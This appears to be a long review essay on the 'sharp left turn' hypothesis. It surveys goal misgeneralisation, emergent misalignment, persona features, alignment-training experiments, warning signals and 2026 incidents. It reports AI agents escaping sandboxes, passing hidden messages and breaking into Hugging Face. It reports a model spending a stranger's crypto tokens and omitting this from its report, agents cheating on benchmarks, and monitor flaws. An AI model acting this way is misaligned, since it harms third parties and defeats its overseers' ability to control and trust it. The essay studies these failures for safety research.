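Suppose the assistant thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its operators and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead unasked is worth −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the operators always judge correctly, asking them is worth 6. But the advantage of asking disappears as the assistant becomes more confident. If it is 99.9% sure that the plan is good, and thinks the operators misjudge one plan in 100, going ahead is worth about 9.97 and asking only about 9.89. Such an agent defers while its operators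 know something it doesn't, which is least likely after a sharp left turn. Thornley's agents, which have no preference between staying on and being shut down, avoid this problem, but nobody has shown that training would produce them.

### Whether an aligned system would protect its goals

Thane Ruthenis (2022), in *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, argues that a sufficiently safe goal should last through the turn if developers instil it beforehand. A well-aligned system would protect its good values for the same reason that a badly aligned one resists correction. Ruthenis even thinks the turn could help, because developers would only have to align a system slightly more capable than themselves, which would then preserve its goal as it became vastly more intelligent.

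The DeepMind group developed a similar plan in November 2022, with more attention to the order of events. The system needs good goals before it understands that it is in training. If it understands this while its goals are still bad, it can fake good behaviour until training ends. *Giving AIs safe motivations* likewise treats preventing such faking as a condition for trusting that good conduct in safe situations will carry over.

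The plan also requires a system that can reflect on its goals before it becomes a powerful general planner. The DeepMind group finds this likely, since even people who aren't especially good at planning can foresee that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. A system with that much foresight might refuse to adopt a new way of thinking that threatened its values. But it could still miss subtle changes in itself, or fail to see where a modification would eventually lead.

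Ruthenis supports his argument by claiming that human values survived the rise of civilisation. One commenter replied that people 500 years ago burned cats alive for entertainment and would have run the galaxy in ways that appal us. The commenter described pointing to love and laughter as the values that survived as "painting on the target after the bullet has been fired". Others thought that past and present people would largely agree if they reflected for long enough. Ruthenis later held his claim less strongly, and said that even two people alive today would probably end up with different goals.

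A more damaging objection is that a system can keep its goal perfectly and still stop doing what people want. Suppose our assistant's goal is never to state anything false. During training, this makes it honest. Once it understands its readers well enough, it can mislead them using only true statements. Ruthenis calls this problem goal translation and lists it as unsolved. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a system that really wanted to be helpful would ask people how to extend its goals to new situations. That is probably right, but such a system already has the goal that Yudkowsky doubts training can produce. So on this argument the hard part of alignment remains, but it comes before the turn, when people can still test and retrain the system.

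### What a new result would have to show

A theorem would support Yudkowsky's view if it proved that training on ratings with realistic, predictable errors gives a learner the goal of earning good ratings, and that more capable learners acquire this goal more reliably. It would support Millidge's view if it proved that training still produces the intended goal when such errors stay below some rate, and if real raters could stay below that rate. A proof that judging an output is easier than producing one would add little, because it would concern a system's knowledge rather than its goals.

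Neither theorem would cover what happens once the assistant starts revising its own concepts. A theorem that did would have to start with a goal stated in the old concepts and show how a learner extends it to new ones. A theorem that gives the agent a fixed goal over complete descriptions of the world assumes this problem is already solved. The most helpful result for optimists would be a proof that some realistic training method makes a learner extend its goal as its trainers would on reflection, or ask them when it can't tell. A proof that learners with identical behaviour in training usually extend their goals in incompatible ways would support the pessimists.

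Studying the network's internals could give more direct evidence about our assistant. Researchers might find that it uses one representation of honesty both to judge other people's statements and to choose its own words. If altering that representation changed both its judgments and its choice of words, and the connection survived months of unsupervised learning, this would be good evidence for Millidge's side. Yudkowsky's argument would look much stronger if the assistant instead chose its words by predicting what readers would believe, and used its concept of honesty only to answer questions about honesty.

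It would also help to know whether current models' good behaviour depends on a lack of ability. *Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?* suggests checking whether models that generalise to different degrees respond differently to the same alignment training. If models that generalised better also adopted the intended goal more faithfully, a theory that predicts the opposite would need revision.

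The most valuable result on correction would be a proof that an agent can keep deferring to people who know less than it does, perform nearly as well on long tasks as an agent that doesn't defer, and build the same deference into the systems it creates. A proof that this is impossible would be worse news the fewer assumptions it made. If it covered only agents with complete preferences, developers could still try to train an agent with incomplete ones.

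## Reading the experiments on how trained values carry over

No theory can yet predict which goal a network will learn, so researchers have trained networks to behave in a certain way, put them in new situations, and recorded what carried over.

### Skilled agents that missed the coin

The earliest of these experiments used small agents in video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and gradient descent makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and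 ran to the end of the level.

They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues something other than what its trainers rewarded. It also happened in a maze, where a simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going there after the cheese had moved. Another agent earned its reward by opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. The agent had come to treat a means as an end, which makes this the result closest to Soares's worry about instrumental incentives. But his argument concerns resources that an agent could use, and this agent had no use for the surplus keys.

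The scores in these experiments are easy to misread because an agent can pick up a coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected 59.13% of the randomly placed coins, and a baseline agent collected 55.50%. The standard agent may have collected slightly more only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to teach an agent to collect coins anywhere. But these changes worked because the researchers already knew which two goals the agent might confuse, and a developer who doesn't know this has no reason to move the coin.

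These results show that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. They don't show that growing skill causes this, since the agents were no more capable after the coin moved than before. They also make the word "goal" seem less precise, because each agent had one component that chose moves and another that estimated future reward, and in CoinRun the two had learned different substitutes for the coin.

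### From insecure code to general misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a much stranger failure in a language model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

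The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Betley's group counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When their most important control presented the same insecure code as material for a computer security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The cause therefore seemed to be what the code implied about its author, who was harming an unsuspecting user in the original version but helping a teacher in the control.

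That control deserves less confidence than it usually gets. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. He found a small difference in the expected direction at the first step of training, but it didn't show up in what the models wrote.

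The broad effect is robust. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it at OpenAI with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields didn't become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers, without showing it any examples. Those rewards contain very little information about how to be malicious, so the model must have learned most of that from its original training.

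Nobody would deliberately train a product this way, but a model might learn to misbehave from ordinary training if the scoring had loopholes. To study this, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models factual documents about reward hacking, then trained them on tasks they could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety work. This experiment is more natural than Betley's because the researchers supplied no examples of sabotage, though they did teach the models about the cheats.

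Wang's group got a milder result from reward hacking on real programming problems. Their model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, so a developer who tested only for villainous answers would have missed the change.

### Two explanations for the spread

Wang's group explains the spread in terms of personas. A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. When developers fine-tune it on bad advice, gradient descent can lower the loss by making the model sound more like a speaker who would give such advice. This can also change what the model says about other subjects, such as dictators, because it imitates that speaker's opinions there too.

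To test this, Wang's group looked at the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activations as combinations of a few features from a set of about 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so researchers can add or subtract it while the model is writing. The group picked the 1,000 features that had grown most during fine-tuning and added each one to the original GPT-4o.

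Ten of them controlled misalignment especially well. The strongest was most active on passages where morally dubious characters were speaking, so the researchers named it the toxic persona. Adding it made a normal model misaligned, and subtracting it made a misaligned model behave better. Several of the others related to sarcasm. The toxic persona also grew noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though misalignment did not yet show up in tests. This makes it a rare example of a progress measure for values, comparable to the ones Nanda's group found for modular addition.

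Fine-tuning also weakens features of the ordinary assistant. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), the feature that weakened most was associated with clear, practical explanation. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all of the researchers' misaligned models, without making the answers incoherent. Adjusting many of the other weakened features could also repair a misaligned model, but did little to misalign a good one. The assistant's features seem to protect against misalignment, while the toxic ones actively cause it.

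Nadaf put the persona account to a harder test. He gave a model the same text twice, once with an instruction saying the author was dangerously reckless and once with an instruction saying the author was careful. From the differences in the activations, he chose a small set of directions before any harmful training. After fine-tuning on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When he removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. When he added the directions to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on bad advice, it gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

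This is good evidence that the directions matter, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf may have blocked its ability to represent any reckless adviser, in which case there was no misconduct to spread. All his measurements come from one model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, which makes it less likely that the persona features are peculiar to GPT-4o. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination.

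Another explanation, the piggyback hypothesis of 2026, ties the behaviour to the chat template, the fixed tokens that software puts around every message to mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Those tokens appear in every fine-tuning example and every test question, so gradient descent could attach the new behaviour to the template instead of the topic. The behaviour would then appear wherever the template does.

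If a persona is responsible for the misconduct, a misaligned model should stay misaligned when researchers put the same question in a different template, and changing the persona features should change its behaviour in any format. If the template is responsible, changing it should remove much of the misconduct. Steering experiments support the persona account, but they don't rule out a role for the template. The assistant feature that OpenAI restored is most active on the last token of the marker that opens each reply. The template might therefore activate a persona, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

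Other evidence suggests that models can tie a behaviour to incidental cues. The forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that a model trained with a fixed system prompt or repeated formatting tokens can learn to behave a certain way only when they are present. A researcher who tests without the cue may then conclude that the behaviour failed to generalise. In *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, the experimenters added obvious signs that the training questions were medical. The models still gave bad medical advice but misbehaved less elsewhere.

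One of the hypotheses behind that experiment also explains why misconduct would spread when the signs that a question is medical are weak. A model that misbehaves only on medical questions has to recognise them. Suppose it misses one in 50 and gives the trained answer to that question a thousandth of the probability it would otherwise have had. This adds 6.9 to the loss on that question, or about 0.14 to the average loss. A model that misbehaves on every question avoids this increase, and its misconduct on other questions doesn't add to the loss because the fine-tuning data contain only medical questions.

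### How far the misconduct reaches

The persona account is also hard to reconcile with how unevenly the misconduct spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to draw more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, but was only −0.07 in the models without harmful fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used activations recorded beforehand to predict where misalignment would appear.

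The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well the method works. Li's group used the network layer where the correlation was strongest, although they found the same pattern at many layers. For every kind of training data except insecure code, one of the four they used, the closer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to be malicious.

They also rewrote datasets in another format while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into short computer functions. This cut misalignment by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets they tried. They then compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. The directions were very similar when both datasets consisted of advice or chat, but had almost nothing in common when one was medical advice and the other was insecure code. Subtracting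 the code model's direction from the medical model made the medical model worse.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from training data and not a change of persona. It does seem to be ordinary generalisation, but it is less certain that no change of persona is involved, because a persona could be more active in contexts that resemble the training data. Their results do count against the simplest persona account, in which every kind of bad data strengthens the same general tendency towards evil.

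This dispute matters for a sharp left turn because the same question arises about good behaviour. If developers have trained a broad, helpful persona, it could plausibly guide a system through fields that its training never covered. If they have instead tied good behaviour to familiar formats, it could disappear when a system spends months learning from its own notes, with no user and no chat template. Some safe behaviour does depend on surface cues. In *The Wrong Kind of Right*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models questions whose text explicitly supported a conclusion that matched a stereotype. Every model sometimes rejected the conclusion but got a matching control question right, at rates between 4.7% and 18.9%. None of the human participants made this mistake.

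### Training good behaviour that spreads

Narrow training in good behaviour might spread, as narrow training in bad behaviour can. Wang's group found that only about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the emergent misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5%. This is reassuring about accidents in fine-tuning, but the model had been well behaved shortly before, so the researchers were restoring its earlier behaviour.

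OpenAI later tried to strengthen good behaviour in a model that nobody had corrupted. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated realistic conversations designed to call for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, avoiding unnecessary risk and remaining open to correction. In one, a user demands a rapid software update for hundreds of warehouse robots to make their lights look brighter for a visitor. Training rewarded answers that stayed useful without taking the risk. These conversations made up 5% of one model's training data, while a comparison model was trained on standard data alone with the same amount of computing power.

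The researchers ran both models through 53 tests of alignment, safety and health, most of which others had built for different purposes. The model with trait training did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found 30 significant improvements and 3 significant declines.

A stricter version used only health conversations for the 5%. That model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, most of which had nothing to do with health. On programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for good conduct rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The gain is large, but a score of 0.400 means the model still cheated often.

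Several controls make the result more convincing. Training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement, so the gains came from the reward rather than the topics. The trait-trained model refused more often, with rates rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But when the researchers looked only at questions both models had answered, it was still better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real user traffic, but by a smaller average of 3.6 points, which is a reason for caution about the headline figure.

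Good behaviour also survived some pressure. An instruction to play a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. When the researchers fine-tuned the trait-trained model on bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model from before reinforcement learning. The second comparison is weaker because the two models differed in the amount of reinforcement learning as well as its content, and a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might make behaviour harder to change.

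Jagadeesh's group also compared alignment scores across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. Models that did well on one test tended to do slightly better on others, with an average correlation of 0.107. A single component accounted for 28.2% of the variation, more than the 15 to 21% expected by chance. In the study of 12 capability benchmarks, the main component accounted for 79.4%, so capability scores rise and fall together much more than alignment scores do. We would expect this if alignment were a looser collection of habits than skill is. But the difference could also arise because extra computing power raises nearly all capability scores at once and may do much less for alignment. The alignment comparison also covered only OpenAI models.

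### Where the effect faded

In a second study, OpenAI researchers tried to instil good behaviour earlier in training, and the effect mostly didn't last. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) concerns midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on text and its reinforcement learning. The researchers started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 synthetic documents in which AI systems choose well in a difficult situation, another on the same number in which they choose badly, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, programming and question answering, with no safety training.

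On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, with the one that had read about good AI systems scoring highest. The gap was smaller on questions from a textbook on AI safety, which were slightly less like the documents. In open conversation, the models that had read about good and bad behaviour performed similarly on most tests, and both did at least as well as the one that had read neither. On one test, the model that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the researchers found no significant difference between the three models' average scores.

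OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the stories ended. The documents may also have been too few, or the wrong kind. Reading about an AI that behaves well is quite different from being rewarded for behaving well, so the failure of the first doesn't cast much doubt on the second.

The two studies also differ in the order of training, which is at least as important. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed their trait training into the reinforcement learning and tested the model at the end. In the midtraining study, a long period of skill training followed the values training. This is closer to a sharp left turn, in which a system gains most of its abilities after its trainers have finished shaping its values. The models lost what the values training had taught them, but their alignment improved on all but one of the conversational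 tests as the skill training went on, even though nobody was rewarding it.

### Why a change of topic is an imperfect stand-in

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, found that across several models, skill survived a change in the form of the input better than safe behaviour did. Together with the CoinRun results, this makes it hard to argue that good behaviour automatically carries over wherever skill does. But given the findings on beneficial traits, it is equally hard to argue that good behaviour stays confined to the situations it was trained in.

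These experiments don't directly measure how likely a sharp left turn is. If one is coming, all the models tested predate it, and both Soares and his critics expect models to behave well at that stage. Experiments in which behaviour breaks down are slightly more informative, but in most of them the breakdown follows a change of topic, format or training data rather than an increase in the system's capability.

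Emergent misalignment is especially easy to misuse as evidence for a sharp left turn, in which the good behaviour that trainers reward fails to carry over. In the original experiment, trainers rewarded bad behaviour and got more of it than they wanted. The experiment could even count against Soares, since it shows that values can generalise very far from a small amount of narrow training. The reward-hacking experiments are more relevant because the bad behaviour in them arose from a flaw in the scoring, as Yudkowsky argues it would.

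A gap between skill and safe behaviour can also result from a difference in the amount of training data. Models acquire most of their skill from an enormous body of text, and developers usually add most of the safe behaviour later with far less data. We should expect any behaviour trained on less data to be more fragile, whether or not it involves values. To test whether values are fragile for some other reason, researchers could teach a harmless skill with the same amount of data at the same stage of training, then compare how well the skill and the safe behaviour survive the same change.

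### Measuring both as capability grows

A direct test would have to make a model more capable after its alignment training had ended. Researchers could do this in stages, by training it further on problems with checkable answers, giving it a better memory, or letting it learn on its own. A second copy would go through the same stages while its alignment training continued. At each stage, researchers would give both copies the same unfamiliar tasks and score skill and conduct separately. CoinRun allowed separate scoring because an agent could clear the obstacles without collecting the coin. A research assistant might be given an experiment whose disappointing result the testers already know. A competent assistant could then report the result honestly or make it look better than it was.

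The researchers would need to look at conduct among the tasks that the system completes. Suppose they got these results:

| Stage | Tasks completed | Honest reports among them, if alignment carries over | Honest reports among them, in a sharp left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 40% | 95% | 94% |
| 3 | 80% | 95% | 40% |

If alignment carries over, the share of all tasks that the system completes but reports on dishonestly still rises from 1% to 4%, because the system completes more tasks. Someone who counted only the dishonest reports would see a fourfold increase and might mistake it for a failure of alignment. In a sharp left turn, the share would rise from 1% to 48%, with nearly all of the increase at the last stage.

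OpenAI's midtraining study comes closest to this design, because the researchers tracked alignment while they trained the models for skill. But the skill and alignment tests used different tasks, the models were small by current standards, and their abilities grew through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the researchers set up rather than through learning on their own. Jagadeesh's group measured skill and alignment in the same models and found that models given trait training scored slightly better in science and programming. However, they compared two ways of training a model rather than one model at several levels of ability. They also found that OpenAI's newer models scored better on beneficial traits than its older ones. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was improving its alignment training over the same period, so it's unclear whether good behaviour would have kept up with ability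 without those improvements.

Even if the full experiment gave a smooth result, Soares could reply that he expects the failure to come with a sudden general gain in ability. Researchers can't produce such a gain on demand, but they can already produce smaller ones. For example, changing the software around GPT-6 Astra sharply raised its score on ARC-AGI-3. Testing its conduct on the same tasks with both kinds of software would show what happens to alignment when ability jumps but the parameters stay the same. Researchers could also compare saved copies of a model from just before and just after an abrupt gain during training. If conduct held steady across many such jumps, including large ones that affected several fields, a sharp left turn would become noticeably less likely. If conduct got worse at the jumps and recovered only when people resumed alignment training, that would be the most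 direct evidence for the hypothesis available from a system still weak enough to study safely.

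## Judging whether people would notice and respond in time

If a system behaved worse when its abilities jumped, the harm would depend on how people responded. The DeepMind group thought people might fail to notice the change or to repair the system's alignment in time. Better measurement helps people notice a problem much more than it helps them repair it.

The faster a system's abilities grow, the less time people have to notice a problem and respond. Suppose developers take 68 days to notice one. If the length of the tasks a system can do doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace, it can do tasks about 1.5 times as long by the time they notice. If the length doubled every week, the tasks would be more than 800 times as long.

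### Whether smooth trends give a warning

In September 2022, a LessWrong post argued that people might be able to see a sharp left turn coming. It cited seven BIG-Bench tasks on which scores jumped while the probability of the correct answer rose smoothly. The author proposed that developers measure the probability that successive models give to deceptive or power-seeking answers, and treat a rising trend as a warning even if the models still rarely chose such answers. Developers might also be able to test remedies early. After some objections, the author clarified that the trend would show whether a behaviour was coming, but not when.

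The most damaging objection was that the post showed smooth curves only for tasks where scores later jumped. If the curves look just as smooth for tasks where scores stay flat, they can't be used to predict which abilities are about to appear. Another commenter agreed that nobody had demonstrated such predictions, but thought it would be easy to try. A forecaster who hadn't seen the large models' scores could try to predict them from the small models' probabilities, the length of the answers and the scoring rule, and he expected this to work. Readers who discussed Schaeffer and colleagues' paper on the same forum also complained that nobody seemed to have recorded predictions beforehand. One of them pointed out that we don't know how low a model's loss must be before it can reorganise a large program by itself.

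A rising probability can also be misleading. In one of Wei and colleagues' figures, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together before they separated. Suppose a small model answers coherently 1% of the time and a large one 50% of the time, and 2% of each model's coherent answers are power-seeking. Power-seeking answers are then 50 times as common in the large model, even though it has no stronger tendency to seek power. Developers would need to compare the trend in power-seeking answers with the trend in coherent answers overall.

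The method also requires an example of the behaviour to measure. It isn't obvious which piece of text should stand in for concealing an ability or breaking into a computer's firmware, and a model that says it wants power may never seek any. One commenter imagined measuring the probability that a chimpanzee would come up with algebra, which would be practically zero even though a closely related species did so. A poor prompt can also produce a flat trend. On one BIG-Bench puzzle, models of all sizes scored about 50% with the usual prompt, but when prompted to reason step by step, their scores rose with size to almost 100%.

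So the 2022 proposal is reasonable for behaviour that developers can already name and produce on demand, but it offers little protection against behaviour that depends on a new way of thinking, the kind Soares expects.

### Alarms that have to exist beforehand

Measurements inside a network might give an earlier warning than its answers do. But Nanda's group could define its progress measures only after working out how the trained network did addition. Measures meant to warn of a sharp left turn would have to work the first time, on a transition nobody has been able to study.

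*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) partly avoids this problem because its signal doesn't require knowing what method the network will learn. It compares the strength and frequency of fluctuations in the training loss with the network's accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 training steps. But the researchers already knew that networks of this type sometimes grok. A harder test would be to choose the signal and the alarm level, apply them to a kind of transition that hadn't informed those choices, and publish the forecast before the training run ended. One successful forecast of that kind would be stronger evidence than a close fit to many past transitions.

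Singular learning theory suggests that some warnings may come very late. In the earlier example, solution B becomes more probable than solution A at about 54,500 training examples, yet at 50,000 the odds against B are still more than 10¹⁷ to 1. Someone watching for the first traces of B would see nothing until just before the switch, even though the balance had been shifting steadily throughout. To predict the switch, they would need to know about B already. A general measure such as effective complexity could show that a network was reorganising, but not what it was turning into. That would be a useful signal to stop and run more tests, provided that it didn't also appear constantly during ordinary training.

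The nearest thing to an alarm for changes in goals is the toxic persona feature, which Wang's group found by deliberately misaligning models. Monitoring it might well catch another model that was becoming malicious, but could easily miss an assistant that still meant well by its own standards and had come to understand honesty differently from its trainers.

Developers could instead try to make abrupt changes less likely. *Grouped Loss may disfavor discontinuous capabilities* proposes changing the loss to account for which training examples tend to improve together. The post tentatively suggests that this might make abilities grow gradually, giving people more time to notice dangerous ones.

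People could also practise on a weaker system. In *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* (2022), Adam Jermyn argues that a first turn near human-level ability would be especially dangerous, because people would have had no chance to study problems like deception in real systems. He suggests putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment failures. A commenter replied that people could study human-level systems too, since containing them in well-built simulations would probably be easy, but that looks much too confident after the events of 2026.

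### What OpenAI noticed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack, running them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers with no internet access). The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Agents later used the service as a message board and a route to the internet. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage of the service in early July didn't know how significant the activity was. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and by 8 July the agents had a new one. The agents broke into Hugging Face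 on 11 July. An OpenAI security alert prompted an investigation on 19 July, 68 days after the first note, and investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

This was mostly a failure to notice, but the change was not too fast for people to catch, as somebody had seen part of the problem six weeks before the break-in. When OpenAI went back over a training run that contributed to the main model, it also found that complicated cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common as training went on. Either rate could have served as a progress measure for misconduct if someone had been tracking it at the time.

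OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents were remarkably open in their written reasoning, where one called the attack "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI had already studied the incident and used hindsight to improve the monitors for its review, so its claim is weaker evidence than a timely alert about a new incident would be.

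Another incident took even longer to discover. According to Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, an OpenAI model needed tokens to set up a program on a cryptocurrency test network. On 26 June it searched 362 addresses, found a stranger's wallet and used the tokens in it, after reasoning that they had no real value. Its final report didn't mention this. OpenAI found out on 25 September, 91 days later, when it extended its monitoring to old records.

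In that case the model's written reasoning included what its report left out, so reading the reasoning was worthwhile. It will remain so only while models write down most of their reasoning. A model that reasoned more silently, or learned to omit the incriminating parts, could behave just as badly and be detected far less often.

OpenAI caught another problem before release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is encouraging evidence that pre-release tests can find a serious problem and that a company will act on the results. But catching a sharp left turn just before release may be too late, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so from inside the laboratory.

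OpenAI acknowledged in December that fixed tests cover only known risks and that more capable models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). The company therefore combines these tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for misconduct.

News since the summer suggests that many other problems went unnoticed at first. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The number is hard to interpret because it would rise if models behaved worse or if people searched old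 records more thoroughly.

### Stopping a system and repairing it

OpenAI has become much quicker to respond, at least on paper. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Under the new rules, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For likely violations of the most important security boundaries, staff should then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

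In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its sandboxes, and some succeeded through previously unknown flaws. The company says it found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

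The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. A flaw like that matters more than a high rate of ordinary misses. A monitor that detects only 5% of forbidden actions still has a more than 99% chance of catching an agent that takes 100 of them, provided each miss is independent. If all the misses have the same cause, it may never catch the agent.

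The pauses show that a leading company will accept considerable cost and delay after a scare. But they were short, and much of the work during them went into containment and monitoring, which only give people more time to repair the model.

AI systems may be able to help fix alignment failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and planned its next attempt from the benchmark scores. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best of these ideas after 6.4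 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

A second experiment is more relevant to a sharp left turn because the model doing the repairs was weaker than the model it was repairing. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the repaired model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only 2 points apart on the Epoch index, which is about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. A sharp left turn could create a much wider capability gap between a system and whoever was trying to repair it.

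The agents also had benchmarks for checking whether a repair had worked. When they optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, and a new kind of failure might have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only over days of work, which would make each repair attempt much slower and could cause alignment to improve more slowly than capability. They didn't test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. None of those attempts became a reported result, but these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

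### Why the incidents were not a sharp left turn

The July agents did their damage by hacking, the skill OpenAI was testing, and there is no sign that they suddenly became much better at many unrelated things. Their misconduct had also grown gradually, and training had rewarded some of it, whereas in a sharp left turn, alignment that used to work stops working. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Some of the original agents had refused to take part. Once staff understood what was happening, they could stop the test runs and lock away the main model.

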